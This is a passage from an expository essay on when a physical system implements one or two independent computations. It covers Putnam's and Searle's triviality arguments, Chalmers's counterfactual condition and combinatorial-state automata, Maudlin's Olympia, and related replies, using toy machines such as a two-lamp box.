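# When One Physical System Implements Two Independent Computations at Once

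## What it is for a system to run one computation, or two

Implementation is the relation between a physical system, such as a laptop or a brain, and an abstract computation that the system carries out. Mathematicians define abstract machines and prove what they can and cannot do, and the proofs hold whether or not anyone builds the machines. Philosophers and scientists also ask what a physical system has to be like to run a particular machine. The question gets harder when someone claims that one system runs two independent machines at once. People make this claim about computers every day, some make it about brains, and researchers who study the insides of neural networks make it about those networks.

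### A box with two lamps

One of the simplest abstract machines is the finite-state machine. It consists of a finite list of states, a finite list of inputs, and a transition rule that gives the next state for each combination of state and input. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, Chalmers (2012) also has the rule give an output at each step, but the lamp example below doesn't need one. A simple counter, for example, has four states, 0, 1, 2 and 3, no inputs, and a rule that takes each number to the next and 3 back to 0. Because the counter is an abstract machine, it has no weight or location.

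Now take a box with two lamps on the front. Once a second the left lamp changes, from dark to lit or from lit to dark. The right lamp changes only if the left lamp was lit just before. Starting from darkness, the box goes down the rows of this table and then back to the top:

| Left lamp | Right lamp | State of the counter |
|---|---|---|
| dark | dark | 0 |
| lit | dark | 1 |
| dark | lit | 2 |
| lit | lit | 3 |

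The table contains a mapping, which assigns physical states of the box to states of the machine. If we add a button that turns off both lamps, the machine also needs inputs. Its transition rule then has eight entries, four for the button up and four for the button down, and the mapping must also assign physical events to inputs.

A lamp's filament can have uncountably many temperatures, but there are only four computational states to assign them to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, the common remedy is to sort the physical states into groups and map the groups to computational states. For example, "lit" is the group of all temperatures above some threshold.

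That is enough to state the simple mapping account, which goes back to Hilary Putnam's papers of the 1960s. In a version close to that of Curtis-Trudel, in *Computation in Context*, a physical system P implements a machine M if and only if:

1. there is a way to sort P's physical states into types, and a function f from those types to the states of M, such that
2. whenever P is in a type p₁ with f(p₁) = m₁, and M's rule leads from m₁ to m₂, P goes on to a type p₂ with f(p₂) = m₂.

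The box passes the test in all four rows. For example, lit-and-dark maps to 1, the rule takes 1 to 2, and the box goes from lit-and-dark to dark-and-lit, which maps to 2.

The second clause does rule out some ways of grouping the states. Suppose someone groups them by how many lamps are lit: none, one or two. "One lamp lit" then covers both lit-and-dark and dark-and-lit. The box goes from lit-and-dark to another state with one lamp lit, but from dark-and-lit to the state with two. So "one" has no single successor, and no inputless machine with those three states fits the box. Grouping by the left lamp alone works. Lit leads to dark and dark leads to lit, so in addition to the counter, the box implements a machine that alternates forever between two states. This is unremarkable, because the alternator is just the counter with half the detail left out. Chalmers accepts that a system implementing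 a complex computation also implements many simpler ones.

A more serious weakness is that the second clause covers only the states the system actually passes through. If someone unplugs the box after two seconds, the clause does not specify what would have followed state 3. Putnam and John Searle used this gap to argue that almost any object runs almost any program, which is why hardly anyone defends the account as it stands.

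Wolpert and Korbel (2025), in *What does it mean for a system to compute?*, give a definition that closes this particular gap. For each machine state y, let φ(y) be the set of physical states that encode it. Let F carry the physical system forward by one step and G do the same for the machine. Their condition then comes to

F(φ(y)) ⊆ φ(G(y)) for every state y.

The condition requires that a system starting anywhere in the set that encodes y evolves into the set that encodes the machine's next state. It must hold for every y, including states that never occur in a particular run.

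### Four things "two computations at once" can mean

The phrase covers at least four situations, and arguments about it often go wrong because the two sides have different ones in mind.

The simplest case is two machines side by side in one box, such as an oven whose housing contains a clock and a thermostat. Chalmers's own example is the computer on his desk, which ran the text editor Emacs and a clock program together. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers 1996) allows that a single system may implement "two independent automata" in this way.

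One process can also implement two computations under two labellings. Hemmo and Shenker (2022), in *The Multiple-Computations Theorem and the Physics of Singling Out a Computation*, describe a system that passes through eight physical states in sequence, S0 to S7. If the even-numbered states are labelled 1 and the odd ones 0, the process reads 10101010. If the first four are labelled 1 and the last four 0, the same process reads 11110000. They distinguish this from the case in which different parts of a brain run different computations, which they regard as unproblematic. (The second string needs a machine with more states than the first. An alternator produces the first, but no two-state machine without inputs produces the second, because 1 is followed sometimes by 1 and sometimes by 0. A machine that produces it needs extra states to keep count.) Shagrir's voltage gate, which computes AND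 under one labelling and OR under another, is another example of one process under two labellings. Most of what *There's Plenty of Room Right Here* (2023) calls "polycomputing", the ability of one substrate to compute different things at the same time, probably is too.

Simulation is a different case, because the system runs one computation by means of another. A laptop that plays a game written for a 1980s console runs its own processor's instructions and uses them to run the console's. Turing's universal machine generalizes this. It takes a description of another machine p and an input x, and returns whatever p would return for x. If we hold p fixed and treat only x as the input, the universal machine computes what p computes. Wolpert and Korbel use this to show that a single universal physical system performs infinitely many computations under suitable mappings.

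Finally, one system may contain two synchronised runs of the same program. A bank's server might run two copies of its payment software in step, so that one can take over if the other crashes. Until one crashes, an observer cannot tell from the output whether there are two runs or one.

Some cases are hard to classify. Searle imagined a man in a room who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by carrying out a program's instructions on slips of paper. Chalmers replies that the room holds two distinct causal organisations, one in the man's brain and one among the marks on the paper, and he compares it to a computer running two independent programs. The comparison seems to overstate their independence, because the paper program halts if the man stops working, while his brain carries on. The room looks more like a simulation in which the man is the processor.

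### Independence

Sorting these cases requires a definition of "independent", which has three steps. The two machines are A and B, with states a and b.

Free setting means that A could be in any of its states whatever state B is in, and vice versa. If A has m states and B has n, the physical system must have states that map to all m × n pairs.

Separate evolution: A's next state depends on a and on A's input, never on b, and the same goes for B.

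Separate inputs: each machine has an input of its own, which someone can vary while holding the other machine's input fixed.

Put together, with i and j for the two inputs, the joint rule has to take the form

(a, b) → (G₁(a, i), G₂(b, j)),

where neither b nor j appears in the first place and neither a nor i in the second.

The box with two lamps satisfies free setting, because all four combinations of lit and dark are available and someone with a screwdriver could start the box in any of them. It fails separate evolution, because the right lamp's next state depends on the left lamp. When the right lamp is dark, it stays dark if the left lamp is dark and lights up if the left lamp is lit. The left lamp alternates regardless of the right one, but dependence in one direction is enough to rule out independence. If we rewired the box so that each lamp simply changed every second, separate evolution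 would hold, and the inputs condition would have nothing to test because neither lamp has an input. If we then rewired it so that a single button changed both lamps, each lamp would still follow from its own last state and its own input, but nobody could drive one without driving the other, so separate inputs would fail.

Relabelling usually fails the first condition, free setting. If one reader writes 1 for a lit lamp and another writes 0, each reading fixes the other completely. But Hemmo and Shenker's example meets the condition, because all four pairs of symbols occur: 1 and 1 at S0, 0 and 1 at S1, 1 and 0 at S4, and 0 and 0 at S5. The problem appears only when the system evolves. S1 and S3 both give the pair 0 and 1, but the second reading stays at 1 after S1 and drops to 0 after S3, so the pair does not determine what the second reading will be next. Free setting is easy to meet by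 itself, because any set of states that one can lay out in a grid will meet it.

Simulation fails the free setting condition because the console's memory is part of the laptop's memory, so fixing the laptop's whole state also fixes the console's.

Computer engineers have needed something like separate evolution and separate inputs for decades, because two users of one machine may not trust each other. In *Verification of Secure Systems*, Rushby proposed proof of separability, in which the engineer proves that the shared machine behaves towards each user just as a private machine would. Real programs meet this sort of standard, but they don't fit the definitions above exactly. Those definitions match one step of the machine to one step of physical time, whereas Emacs and the clock take turns on the processor, so neither advances at every tick of the hardware. Wolpert and Korbel point out that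 a more elaborate definition could let the two run at different rates. Such a definition would require each program to continue from its own last state when its turn comes.

### Layers, activations and interventions

The same questions arise for artificial neural networks. A network takes in a list of numbers, which may encode an image or a sentence, and passes it through a series of layers. In the basic design, each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function to each sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which the next layer takes as input. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed and correspond to the transition rule. The activations change with every input and correspond to the state, and depth in the network corresponds to time. Intervening on an activation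 means stopping the calculation partway, overwriting one or more of the numbers, and letting the remaining layers continue from the altered values. If a layer yields (0.2, 1.7, 0) and a researcher changes the 1.7 to 0, any change in the final output is due to that one number. This is equivalent to reaching into the box and switching on a lamp by hand. Researchers cannot intervene on a living brain with nearly the same precision.

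### Why some mappings have to be wrong

When computer scientists explain a system's behavior, they ordinarily assume that some mappings are right and others are not. Curtis-Trudel gives the example of a laptop that takes time proportional to n² to sort a list of n items. It takes this long because it runs selection sort. If it ran mergesort instead, the time would grow only as n log n. But if every mapping counts, the laptop also runs mergesort and every other sorting method, so selection sort no longer explains its speed. Predictions would fail too, because a robot that implements every path-finding algorithm at once could take any path through an obstacle course.

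All of this is compatible with an object having more than one correct description. Chalmers denies that there is a canonical mapping from an object to "the" computation it performs, but he holds that whether the object implements a given computation is an objective matter. Curtis-Trudel borrows a comparison from the logician Gottlob Frege. The same pile can be counted as fifty-two cards or as one pack, and both counts are correct, but a count of fifty-one cards would be wrong.

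The number of computations matters more for brains, at least to anyone who thinks that running the right program is enough to have a mind. On that view, the number of computations may be the number of minds. Chalmers accepts this, and would expect two minds in a computer that ran two sufficiently complex AI programs side by side. Shagrir argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that two labellings of one set of circuits could also give two minds, and he treats this as a reason to doubt that running a program is enough to have a mind.

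Mappings also differ in where they come from. Wolpert and Korbel separate constructed computers, whose designers chose in advance which voltages stand for which symbols, from systems like cells and brains, where the scientist has to infer the mapping or impose one. Egan, in *Some Physical Systems (Literally) Compute*, describes a computational account of a capacity such as edge detection as a mapping between an abstract structure and a causal one, so a neuroscientist who gets the mapping wrong also gets the account wrong. Trained neural networks fall in between. Engineers wrote the arithmetic and know what every number in it is, but training set the weights, and no engineer decided which activations would stand for which variable of which algorithm. A researcher who says that a network runs two separate algorithms has to supply that mapping, and needs some reason to prefer it to another under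 which the network runs only one.

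## Arguments that any object runs any program, and the counterfactual reply

Under the simple mapping account, whether a system implements a computation depends only on the states it actually passes through, and a pail of water passes through a great many. In the 1970s the philosopher Ian Hinckfuss imagined such a pail standing in the sun. According to Shagrir's *The Nature of Physical Computation* (2022), Hinckfuss's point was that the pail has the same functional organisation as a human being if we sort its states in a suitable way.

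Searle made the same kind of claim about a wall in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address. He said that the wall behind him was running Wordstar, a word processor of the period, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. He added that a big enough wall would run any program, including whatever program the brain runs. Searle offered no proof, but according to Shagrir, Jack Copeland supplied one in 1996 for any object with enough distinguishable parts. In Copeland's proof, the machine's registers, which store numbers, can be in different parts of the object at different times. Copeland disliked the result and took it as a reason to look for a better notion of implementation.

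Searle himself thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably rule out the claim that the wall runs Wordstar. But that would not by itself answer his deeper objection, which was that nothing in physics makes a state a 0 or a 1, and that observers assign these symbols.

### Putnam's construction

Putnam gave the argument in detail in an appendix to his book *Representation and Reality* (1988). It covers finite-state machines without inputs and rests on two assumptions about physics. The first is that electromagnetic and gravitational fields are continuous. The second, on which the argument mainly depends, is that an ordinary object is never in exactly the same total state twice. Putnam reasons that radiation and gravity from natural clocks reach every ordinary object, so its state always carries some trace of the time. Chalmers notes that such signals might occasionally cancel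 out, but he does not contest the assumption, because a result about every object that never repeats its total state would still be striking.

Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:04, and the two-state alternator, with its states called A and B. The construction goes like this:

1. Divide the time into four intervals of one minute. Each includes its first instant but not its last, so that no instant falls into two intervals.
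2. Let r₁ be the set of all total states that the rock is in during the first minute, r₂ the set for the second minute, and so on up to r₄.
3. Because the rock never repeats a total state, the four sets don't overlap. Anyone who knew the rock's exact state could tell which set it belonged to without looking at a watch.
4. Define a new physical state a as "r₁ or r₃", and another, b, as "r₂ or r₄". Logicians call an either-or grouping of this kind a disjunction.
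5. Map a to A and b to B.

The rock goes through a, b, a, b, which the mapping turns into A, B, A, B. This is what the alternator's rule requires, so the rock passes the test. (Putnam's own example was the same machine over seven minutes.)

A different machine, a latch, has states C and D. It moves from C to D and then stays in D, like a smoke alarm with no reset button. For the latch, we define c as r₁ and d as "r₂ or r₃ or r₄".

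| Time | State of the rock | Alternator | Latch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00–12:01 | r₁ | A | C |
| 12:01–12:02 | r₂ | B | D |
| 12:02–12:03 | r₃ | A | D |
| 12:03–12:04 | r₄ | B | D |

The rock now "runs" both machines, though nothing about the rock has changed. Adding a third machine would only require a third column. Any inputless machine, started in any state, produces some sequence of four states, and we can assign any such sequence to the r's because they are all different.

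The two machines are not independent, though. Free setting requires a state of the rock for each of the four pairs, and the table has no state that counts as having the alternator at B and the latch at C. We could assign that pair to a state the rock never reached, but the construction gives no reason to expect that the rock would have gone from there to a state that counts as A and D.

### What would have happened otherwise

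Chalmers objects that Putnam's construction covers only a single run, while a machine's rule also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. Other critics complain that states like "r₁ or r₃" are unnatural, but Chalmers doesn't rely on that complaint because he sees no objective line between natural and unnatural states that would support it.

The rock falls short in two ways. First, even the transitions that did happen were not reliable. If a cloud had covered the sun at 12:02, the rock might have left r₂ for a state that belongs to none of the four sets. Putnam tried to show that each state determined the next by arguing that a mathematically omniscient being could calculate what the rock would do. But the being has to know the conditions at the rock's surface during the following minutes as well as at the start. Chalmers replies that this amounts to giving the being part of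 the answer.

Second, many machines have states that they don't enter on a given run. Suppose we add two states to the alternator, E and F, with the rule that E leads to F and F leads to A. A run that starts at A never enters them. Putnam's construction assigns no physical states to E and F, and if we pick some at random, those physical states will almost certainly not lead where the rule requires.

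So Chalmers adds what this report calls the counterfactual condition. The mapping f must cover every state of the machine, and for every transition P → Q in the machine's rule,

if the system were in any physical state p with f(p) = P, it would go into some state q with f(q) = Q.

The "if" in the condition has to mean more than "whenever this happened". On that weak reading, the condition holds automatically for any state that never occurred, because there are no cases in which it failed. Much the same requirement follows from Wolpert and Korbel's formula, which quantifies over every machine state.

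Putnam had objected in advance to one appeal to counterfactuals. On David Lewis's analysis, "a caused b" means that b would not have happened without a, and we judge this by considering the possible worlds most similar to ours. Putnam thought that similarity between worlds was vaguer than the notion of implementation it was supposed to explain. Chalmers answers that his condition doesn't depend on similarity, because it covers all, or perhaps most, situations in which the system is in state p. The law of gravity is general in the same way, and a force that held only between 12:00 and 12:07 today would not count as a law.

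A small example shows how the counterfactual condition can rule out a claimed implementation. Mallah (2007), in *The Many Computations Interpretation (MCI) of Quantum Mechanics*, considers a digital clock that counts up in binary and then returns to zero. The clock reaches every number from every other, but that isn't enough for it to follow every rule, even if we choose when to look. Suppose it counts 0, 1, 2, 3 and back to 0, one step a second, and the rule takes 0 to 3 and 1 to 2. If we look at three-second intervals, 0 leads to 3, but if the clock had been at 1, it would have been at 0 three seconds later, not at 2. We also can't wait three seconds after a 0 and one second after a 1, because then we would be using our knowledge of the clock's state to decide when to look.

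### A clock and a dial

Mallah's clock fails because its numerals have fixed meanings. Chalmers himself proves that a clock does much better if we may group its states as we like. He needs only two simple parts, a clock and a dial. A clock, in his sense, is any subsystem that reliably goes through a series of different states whatever its surroundings do. A dial is a subsystem that has as many states as we need and stays in whichever one it is put in. Chalmers thinks most objects contain both. For example, a pattern of radioactive decay might serve as the clock, and marks on a rock as the dial.

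His claim is that any system with a clock and a dial implements every inputless finite-state machine, even under the counterfactual condition. Write [i, j] for the state in which the clock is at i and the dial at j. The clock moves on and the dial doesn't, so [1, 1] leads to [2, 1] and then to [3, 1], however the system got into [1, 1]. We then build the mapping one dial position at a time:

1. Suppose that the dial is in fact at 1. Assign [1, 1] to the machine's starting state, and assign [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on to the states that follow it under the machine's rule.
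2. If some machine state has not come up, assign [1, 2] to it, and assign [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on to its successors.
3. Go on to [1, 3], [1, 4] and so on until no machine state is left over. The machine has finitely many states, so this comes to an end.
4. For each machine state, form the disjunction of all the physical states assigned to it.

If the same latch starts in D with the dial at 1, it stays in D and never enters C. So we assign [1, 2] to C and the later states in that row to D. If the dial had been at 2 when the clock started, the system would have been in C and then gone on to D. This counterfactual is true because the clock would have advanced and the dial would have stayed at 2.

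The proof has a gap because the clock's last state has no successor. Chalmers closes this gap by assuming a clock that never runs out of new states, and he thinks most continuous systems contain one.

The same proof also yields two machines, because a pair of inputless machines is itself an inputless machine. Its states are pairs of states, and its rule moves both members of the pair at once. For the alternator and the latch, two dial positions are enough:

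| | Clock at 1 | Clock at 2 | Clock at 3 | Clock at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dial at 1 | A, C | B, D | A, D | B, D |
| Dial at 2 | B, C | A, D | B, D | A, D |

The first letters in each row follow the alternator's rule and the second letters follow the latch's. Unlike the rock, this system has a physical state for each of the four pairs, so free setting holds. Separate evolution also holds, because every state marked A leads to one marked B, whether the letter beside it is C or D, and the latch's next state is always D, whatever the alternator's state. There are no inputs to test. The clock and dial therefore satisfy the counterfactual condition, and under this mapping they also satisfy the definition of two independent computations. Adding the second machine required only one more dial position, and a dial can have as many positions as we need.

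It is hard to believe that the system contains two machines, because no part of it is the alternator or the latch. When the clock is at 2 and the dial is at 1, the alternator is in state B and the latch is in state D. Returning the latch to C while leaving the alternator in B would require both turning back the clock and moving the dial. Chalmers's eventual remedy is the combinatorial-state automaton, whose state is a list of components, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the system.

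### Adding inputs

Before he gets to that remedy, Chalmers tries a simpler one, which is to consider machines with inputs and outputs. He points out that machines without inputs have hardly any structure. From any state, such a machine follows a single path without branching until it enters a loop. A wind-up toy or a videotape of somebody's life can follow such a path. But a person would have done something different if the world had been different. This holds even for someone who is blind, deaf and paralysed, since a signal in the optic nerve would still have changed what the brain did next.

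Putnam conceded that rocks can't run programs that take inputs and produce outputs. An object needs inputs and outputs of the right kind, and we can't choose what counts as an input as freely as we choose what counts as an inner state. He claimed instead that any object with the right relation between inputs and outputs implements every machine with that relation, whatever goes on inside. If so, functionalism, the view that a mind consists in a certain inner organization, collapses into behaviorism, because anything with the right behavior also has the right inner organization.

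A clock and a dial don't support this claim. Suppose that a machine in state A goes to B on input 0 but stays in A on input 1. The clock and dial go from [1, 1] to [2, 1] on either input, so [2, 1] would have to stand for both B and A. To avoid this, Chalmers adds an input memory, such as a list of all the inputs so far, which goes into a different state for every possible sequence of inputs. The system then never reaches the same physical state by two different routes, and we can assign to each list the state that the machine would have reached after those inputs. If some machine states never come up, other dial positions give new starting points as before.

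This trick also works for two machines with separate inputs. Imagine a box that only logs, once a second, whether someone pressed its button and whether a light was shining on it. One machine tracks whether the number of presses is even or odd. The other is a latch that records whether there has been any light.

| Latest entry in the log | Presses so far | Light so far |
|---|---|---|
| none | even | no |
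| press, dark | odd | no |
| no press, light | odd | yes |
| press, dark | even | yes |

All four combinations occur. The first machine's next state depends on its own last state and the button, and the second's depends on its own last state and the light. Anyone can work the button without touching the light. The box therefore meets all three parts of the definition of independence. It also meets the counterfactual condition, because a different series of presses would have produced a different log, which the mapping would have assigned correctly. But to learn from the log whether the number of presses is even, someone has to count them, so the person who applies the mapping does the computing and the box only stores the information.

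Machines with outputs are harder to implement in this way, because the box must produce the right outputs by some other means. But this requirement excludes less than it seems to. Chalmers describes a machine that takes in a number, does a long calculation to determine whether it is prime, and then outputs zero in either case. A device that always outputs zero implements this prime-tester if it has a dial and an input memory attached. Chalmers calls this "quite counterintuitive" but accepts that it follows from the definition. The definition also comes close to behaviorism, because two people who behave alike would implement the same machines if each carried a dial and a video camera to record inputs.

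One objection is that the log has no effect on the device's output. Chalmers considers a similar requirement of causal relevance and doubts that it would work. The genuine prime-tester's calculations have no effect on its output either. Another objection is that a real log eventually runs out of room, and the condition then fails. But humans have finite lifetimes too, and Chalmers doubts that we meet the condition any better.

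### Machinery that never moves

The counterfactual condition therefore lets in too much, but it has also drawn the opposite complaint, that it makes computation depend on things that never happen. The best-known version is in Maudlin's *Computation and Consciousness* (1989), which argues against the view that running the right program is enough for having a conscious experience. Maudlin agrees that running a program involves counterfactuals, and he asks how somebody's present toothache could depend on them. His argument does not rely on the claim that objects like rocks or pails run arbitrary programs. *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"* points out that he assumes suitable counterfactual restrictions are enough to block the triviality arguments.

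Maudlin starts with an ordinary computer called Klara, which runs a program on a particular input and, on the view he is attacking, has a toothache during the run. Klara's memory is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. The run uses the troughs in a fixed order, so Maudlin rearranges them in that order. Where the run returns to an earlier trough, he adds a second trough and joins the two by a pipe. A much simpler machine can now reproduce the run, using an arm that travels along the row and fills or empties each trough as Klara would have done. The arm does not respond to what is in the troughs, so by itself it computes nothing of interest.

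Maudlin then restores the counterfactual behavior. He fits each trough with a float, set at the water's level in the normal run. A chain connects each float to its own copy of Klara, which a block of wood in the gears holds at the corresponding step. If the water is at the wrong level, the float moves and the chain pulls out the block. That copy of Klara then takes over, and the arm stops. Maudlin calls the apparatus Olympia. Whatever is on the tape, Olympia goes through the states that the program prescribes, so it runs the program. On the normal input, however, only the arm does any work, and the floats and the copies of Klara stay still.

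We could disable the copies by hanging a thin piece of metal between the gear teeth of each one, so that the gears would jam if the block came out, or by letting the chains rust until they would snap if a float pulled on them. Either change destroys the counterfactuals, so Olympia no longer runs the program, but the arm, the water and the floats do exactly what they did before. If running the program produces the toothache, then the toothache stops as soon as the chains become too weak, although nothing that moves has changed. Maudlin thinks this can't be right, because an experience at a given time should depend on what is physically going on at that time. He compares this to removing pins from a pinball table. If the ball never comes near those pins, it follows the same path for the same reasons, even though other shots would now go differently.

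The same objection applies to brains. If experience depends on what neurons would have done in other circumstances, a surgeon could end an experience by cutting a connection between neurons that were not going to fire anyway, even though every neuron that does fire goes on as before. Campero, Shiller and colleagues (2025), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a related observation by the philosopher Colin Klein: anaesthetics presumably work by blocking activity that would otherwise have taken place, not by disabling neurons that would have stayed silent. They add that not everyone shares the intuition that inactive parts don't matter. Integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to a system's whole structure of causes and effects, counts inactive parts as well, and in a neural network a unit whose value is zero still carries information.

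Maudlin's argument is weaker than it first appears as an objection to the counterfactual condition itself, because capacities often depend on events that never occur. A calculator whose display is stuck on 9 shows the right answer to 3 × 3, but it isn't multiplying, because it would also have shown 9 for 3 × 4. This dependence becomes a problem when someone uses computation to explain an experience that is happening now. Maudlin also tries to extend the argument to intelligence, imagining an Olympia that solves a problem intelligently with the pieces of metal out of the way and stupidly with them in place, though it produces the same answer by the same movements. That is odd, but it seems less odd than the toothache case, since we already judge intelligence partly by what someone would do with other problems.

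Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, defends the computational view by tying implementation to dispositions instead of bare counterfactuals. On his account, the activity of computing depends only on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing, and requires no extra structure. An object can keep a disposition even when the corresponding counterfactual is false. A glass packed in foam would not break if someone dropped it, but it is still fragile, because the foam has not altered the glass. In the same way, a piece of metal beside a motionless gear need not alter the part that computes. The account works well for brains and ordinary computers, whose working parts would themselves respond to a different input. It fits Olympia less well, because the arm has no disposition to respond to a different tape; the copies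 of Klara do, but they aren't moving. A dispositional account can agree with Maudlin that the metal makes no difference to the activity, but then it seems that the arm's run never counted as running Klara's program.

Mallah instead argues that activity alone can't settle what a system computes. He imagines a heap of electronic switches, wired together at random except that each switch responds to, say, four others as if they were its neighbors on a grid. The heap then runs a cellular automaton, a grid of cells in which each cell's next state depends on its neighbors. Someone could discover this by tracing which switch affects which, but not by watching the switches flicker. If a second heap flickered at random and happened to match the first for a while, it would not be running the automaton. Since the activity of the two heaps would be the same during that time, the difference has to lie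 in their causal connections.

Mallah says of Olympia that a computer that would derail on the wrong input still implements some machine, though not the original one, and that this related machine may be enough for consciousness. A system that only replays the right activity, without checking at each step whether it should derail, implements nothing interesting. The distinction is sensible but doesn't cover all of Maudlin's cases. If the rusted chains snapped, the copies of Klara would never start, and nothing would stop the arm from carrying on over the wrong tape, so this system is only a replay. Mallah therefore still has to say that a little rust on an idle chain can separate a system that might be conscious from one that can't be.

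A third reply, in *Conscious Computations*, is that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function with the computations that a system actually carries out. The distinction helps if experience depends on the particular run rather than the whole machine table. But anyone who gives this reply has to explain why Putnam's rock, which also matches a particular run, doesn't have the experience too.

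### Many computations under the same physics

Even if we keep the counterfactual condition and somehow exclude logs and dials, a system will usually still implement more than one computation. According to Hemmo and Shenker's multiple-computations theorem, a system that implements one computation also implements others, and physics doesn't single out any of them as the one the system performs. This result is more modest than Putnam's because it doesn't imply that every object runs every program.

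The theorem is based on statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that relates a system's detailed state (the position and velocity of every particle) to coarser properties such as temperature. A coarse state is a set of detailed states. The system has only one detailed history, but there are many ways to divide its possible states into sets, and each division gives a different coarse history.

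Their eight-state process reads 10101010 under one labelling and 11110000 under another, and the counterfactual condition doesn't rule out either one. If the last state leads back to the first, each labelling gives the same repeating pattern whichever state the system starts in. Both patterns therefore follow from the system's laws, not just from what happened in one run.

Hemmo and Shenker deny that a system's interaction with its surroundings is enough to settle which computation it performs. Suppose the system is connected to a printer that prints 10101010. The printer is another physical system, and its states can also be divided in more than one way, so the connection does not remove the ambiguity. Chalmers can accept both readings, because he never thought that an object has a single correct computational description. The theorem is more troubling for someone who believes that a brain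 has a particular mind because it performs a particular computation, and that physics alone fixes which computation this is.

### Accepting the result

Schweizer (2019), in *Triviality Arguments Reconsidered*, keeps the simple mapping account and grants that Hinckfuss's pail runs whatever program the brain runs. He argues that this does no harm to a computational science of the mind, because it implies that the pail has a mind only if running the program is enough for having one. Most defenders of computational theories keep that premise and deny that the pail runs the program, but Schweizer gives up the premise. He points out that other sciences do without simple conditions of this kind, such as one that would settle when a mass of cells is a brain or when a body of rock is a tectonic plate.

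He holds that what we are trying to explain restricts which mappings count. A model of a Coca-Cola machine has to take real coins as inputs and real cans as outputs, and its inner states have to correspond to the steps by which the coin releases the can. A computational model of the brain has to do the same for speech and behavior, and should also predict which neural state comes next. The pail does nothing that needs a psychological explanation, so nobody needs a model of it. This also gives him an answer to Curtis-Trudel's worry about the laptop that runs every sorting method at once, because only a mapping that follows the laptop's working parts explains why the sorting takes as long as it does.

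Putnam's rock is a good case for Schweizer. Both columns of the rock's table are correct under the simple mapping account, but both are useless for prediction, because we have to find out what state the rock is in at 12:03 before we can assign that state to anything. The log of presses and lights is a harder case, since its mapping lets us correctly predict the response to every future series of inputs. Schweizer could reply that we can predict just as much from the log's physical description, so describing it as two machines adds nothing.

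If implementation depends on a mapping that people choose for their purposes, as Schweizer holds, then no fact about a system by itself settles whether it "really" runs two computations. Schweizer accepts this and treats implementation as a matter of degree. On his view, someone who claims that a network runs two separate algorithms would still have to show that the mapping is a good explanation, but not that it is the truth about what the network implements.

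Schweizer also sets a demanding standard for a good explanation. Neuroscientists describe a circuit that controls eye movements as computing an integral, because it turns signals about the eye's velocity into signals about its position. Schweizer objects that this description specifies the function but not the steps, so it doesn't even satisfy the simple mapping account. By the same standard, to show that a piece of brain runs two computations, a neuroscientist would need two procedures, with the intermediate steps of each matched to what the neurons do, and not just two input-output functions.

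## Requiring separate variables to have separate physical bases

The clock and dial could count as both an alternator and a latch at once because the two machines were allowed to use the same parts. Chalmers designed combinatorial-state automata to rule out this sharing.

### Combinatorial-state automata

In a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA), the total state is a list of substates [S¹, S², …, Sⁿ]. Each substate has a finite number of possible values, like one square on a Turing machine's tape. The transition rule has a separate clause for each substate, which gives its next value from the current values of all the substates and any inputs. In many machines, each clause uses only a few of the substates.

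On Chalmers's definition, a physical system implements a CSA if:

1. the system divides into n distinct physical regions, one for each entry, and a mapping assigns the states of each region to the values of its entry;
2. the counterfactual condition holds region by region: from every total state and with every input, each region would go into a state that maps to the value the rule requires, and the system would give the right output.

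The box with two lamps is an example with two bits. Write L and R for the lamps, with 1 for lit and 0 for dark. The rule is

L′ = 1 − L,
R′ = R if L = 0, and 1 − R if L = 1.

This is the four-state counter again, now in two pieces, and the box implements it because each bit has its own lamp.

A clock and a dial can't do the same. If L gets the clock and R gets the dial, then R has to change whenever L is 1, but a dial never moves by itself. If L gets the dial instead, L never changes. Two clocks do a little better, because we could label the right-hand clock's states 0, 0, 1, 1 to match R when the box starts from darkness. But if someone advances the left-hand clock one step at the start, L begins at 1 and the rule requires R to change a second earlier. The right-hand clock has no connection to the left-hand one, so it still goes 0, 0, 1, 1.

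CSAs have no extra computing power, since for every finite CSA there is an ordinary finite-state machine that does the same thing. They demand more only of the physical system, which must have a separate region for each variable. Without that requirement, we could take any system that implements the counter as four unstructured states, define "L = 1" as "state 1 or state 3" and "R = 1" as "state 2 or state 3", and say it has two bits. Sprevak (2012), in *Three Challenges to Chalmers on Computational Implementation*, makes the point with arithmetic. A list of numbers can be packed into a single number, such as 2 to the power of the first entry times 3 to the power of the second, and unpacked again without loss. Writing a state as a list therefore only changes the notation unless we add a condition about the parts of the system.

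To apply the condition to two computations, we can list the substates of both machines together and require a separate region for each. This excludes the system with one clock and one dial, but it does little to exclude systems with two clocks and two dials. If one clock and dial are in one pebble and the other pair is in a second, the first pebble can implement the alternator and the second the latch. Each machine has only one substate, which has its own pebble, and neither machine's rule mentions the other, so the pebbles don't have to interact. The only reason the two-lamp counter could not be implemented this way is that R has to respond to L. Brown (2012), in *Combinatorial-state automata and models of computation*, suggests more broadly that finite CSAs without inputs have trivial implementations much like those that CSAs were supposed to exclude. A claim about two independent computations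 therefore means little unless each machine has several substates that affect one another.

### Parts that remember everything

Requiring the parts to interact makes false implementations harder to construct, but Chalmers himself found a way to construct them anyway. He first tried having each part record its own past and the inputs. This fails because such a part ends up in the same state whatever the other parts do, while the rule usually requires its next value to depend on them.

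So he has every part copy the contents of all the parts. For the two-lamp counter, we can use two notebooks. At the start, the left one contains the value of L and the right one the value of R. Once a second, someone replaces the contents of each notebook with the left one's contents followed by the right one's. If L was 1 and R was 0, both notebooks now contain "10". The rule takes this state to L = 0 and R = 1, so we map "10" to 0 when it is in the left notebook and to 1 when it is in the right. A second later both contain "1010", which we map to 1 in either notebook, and so on.

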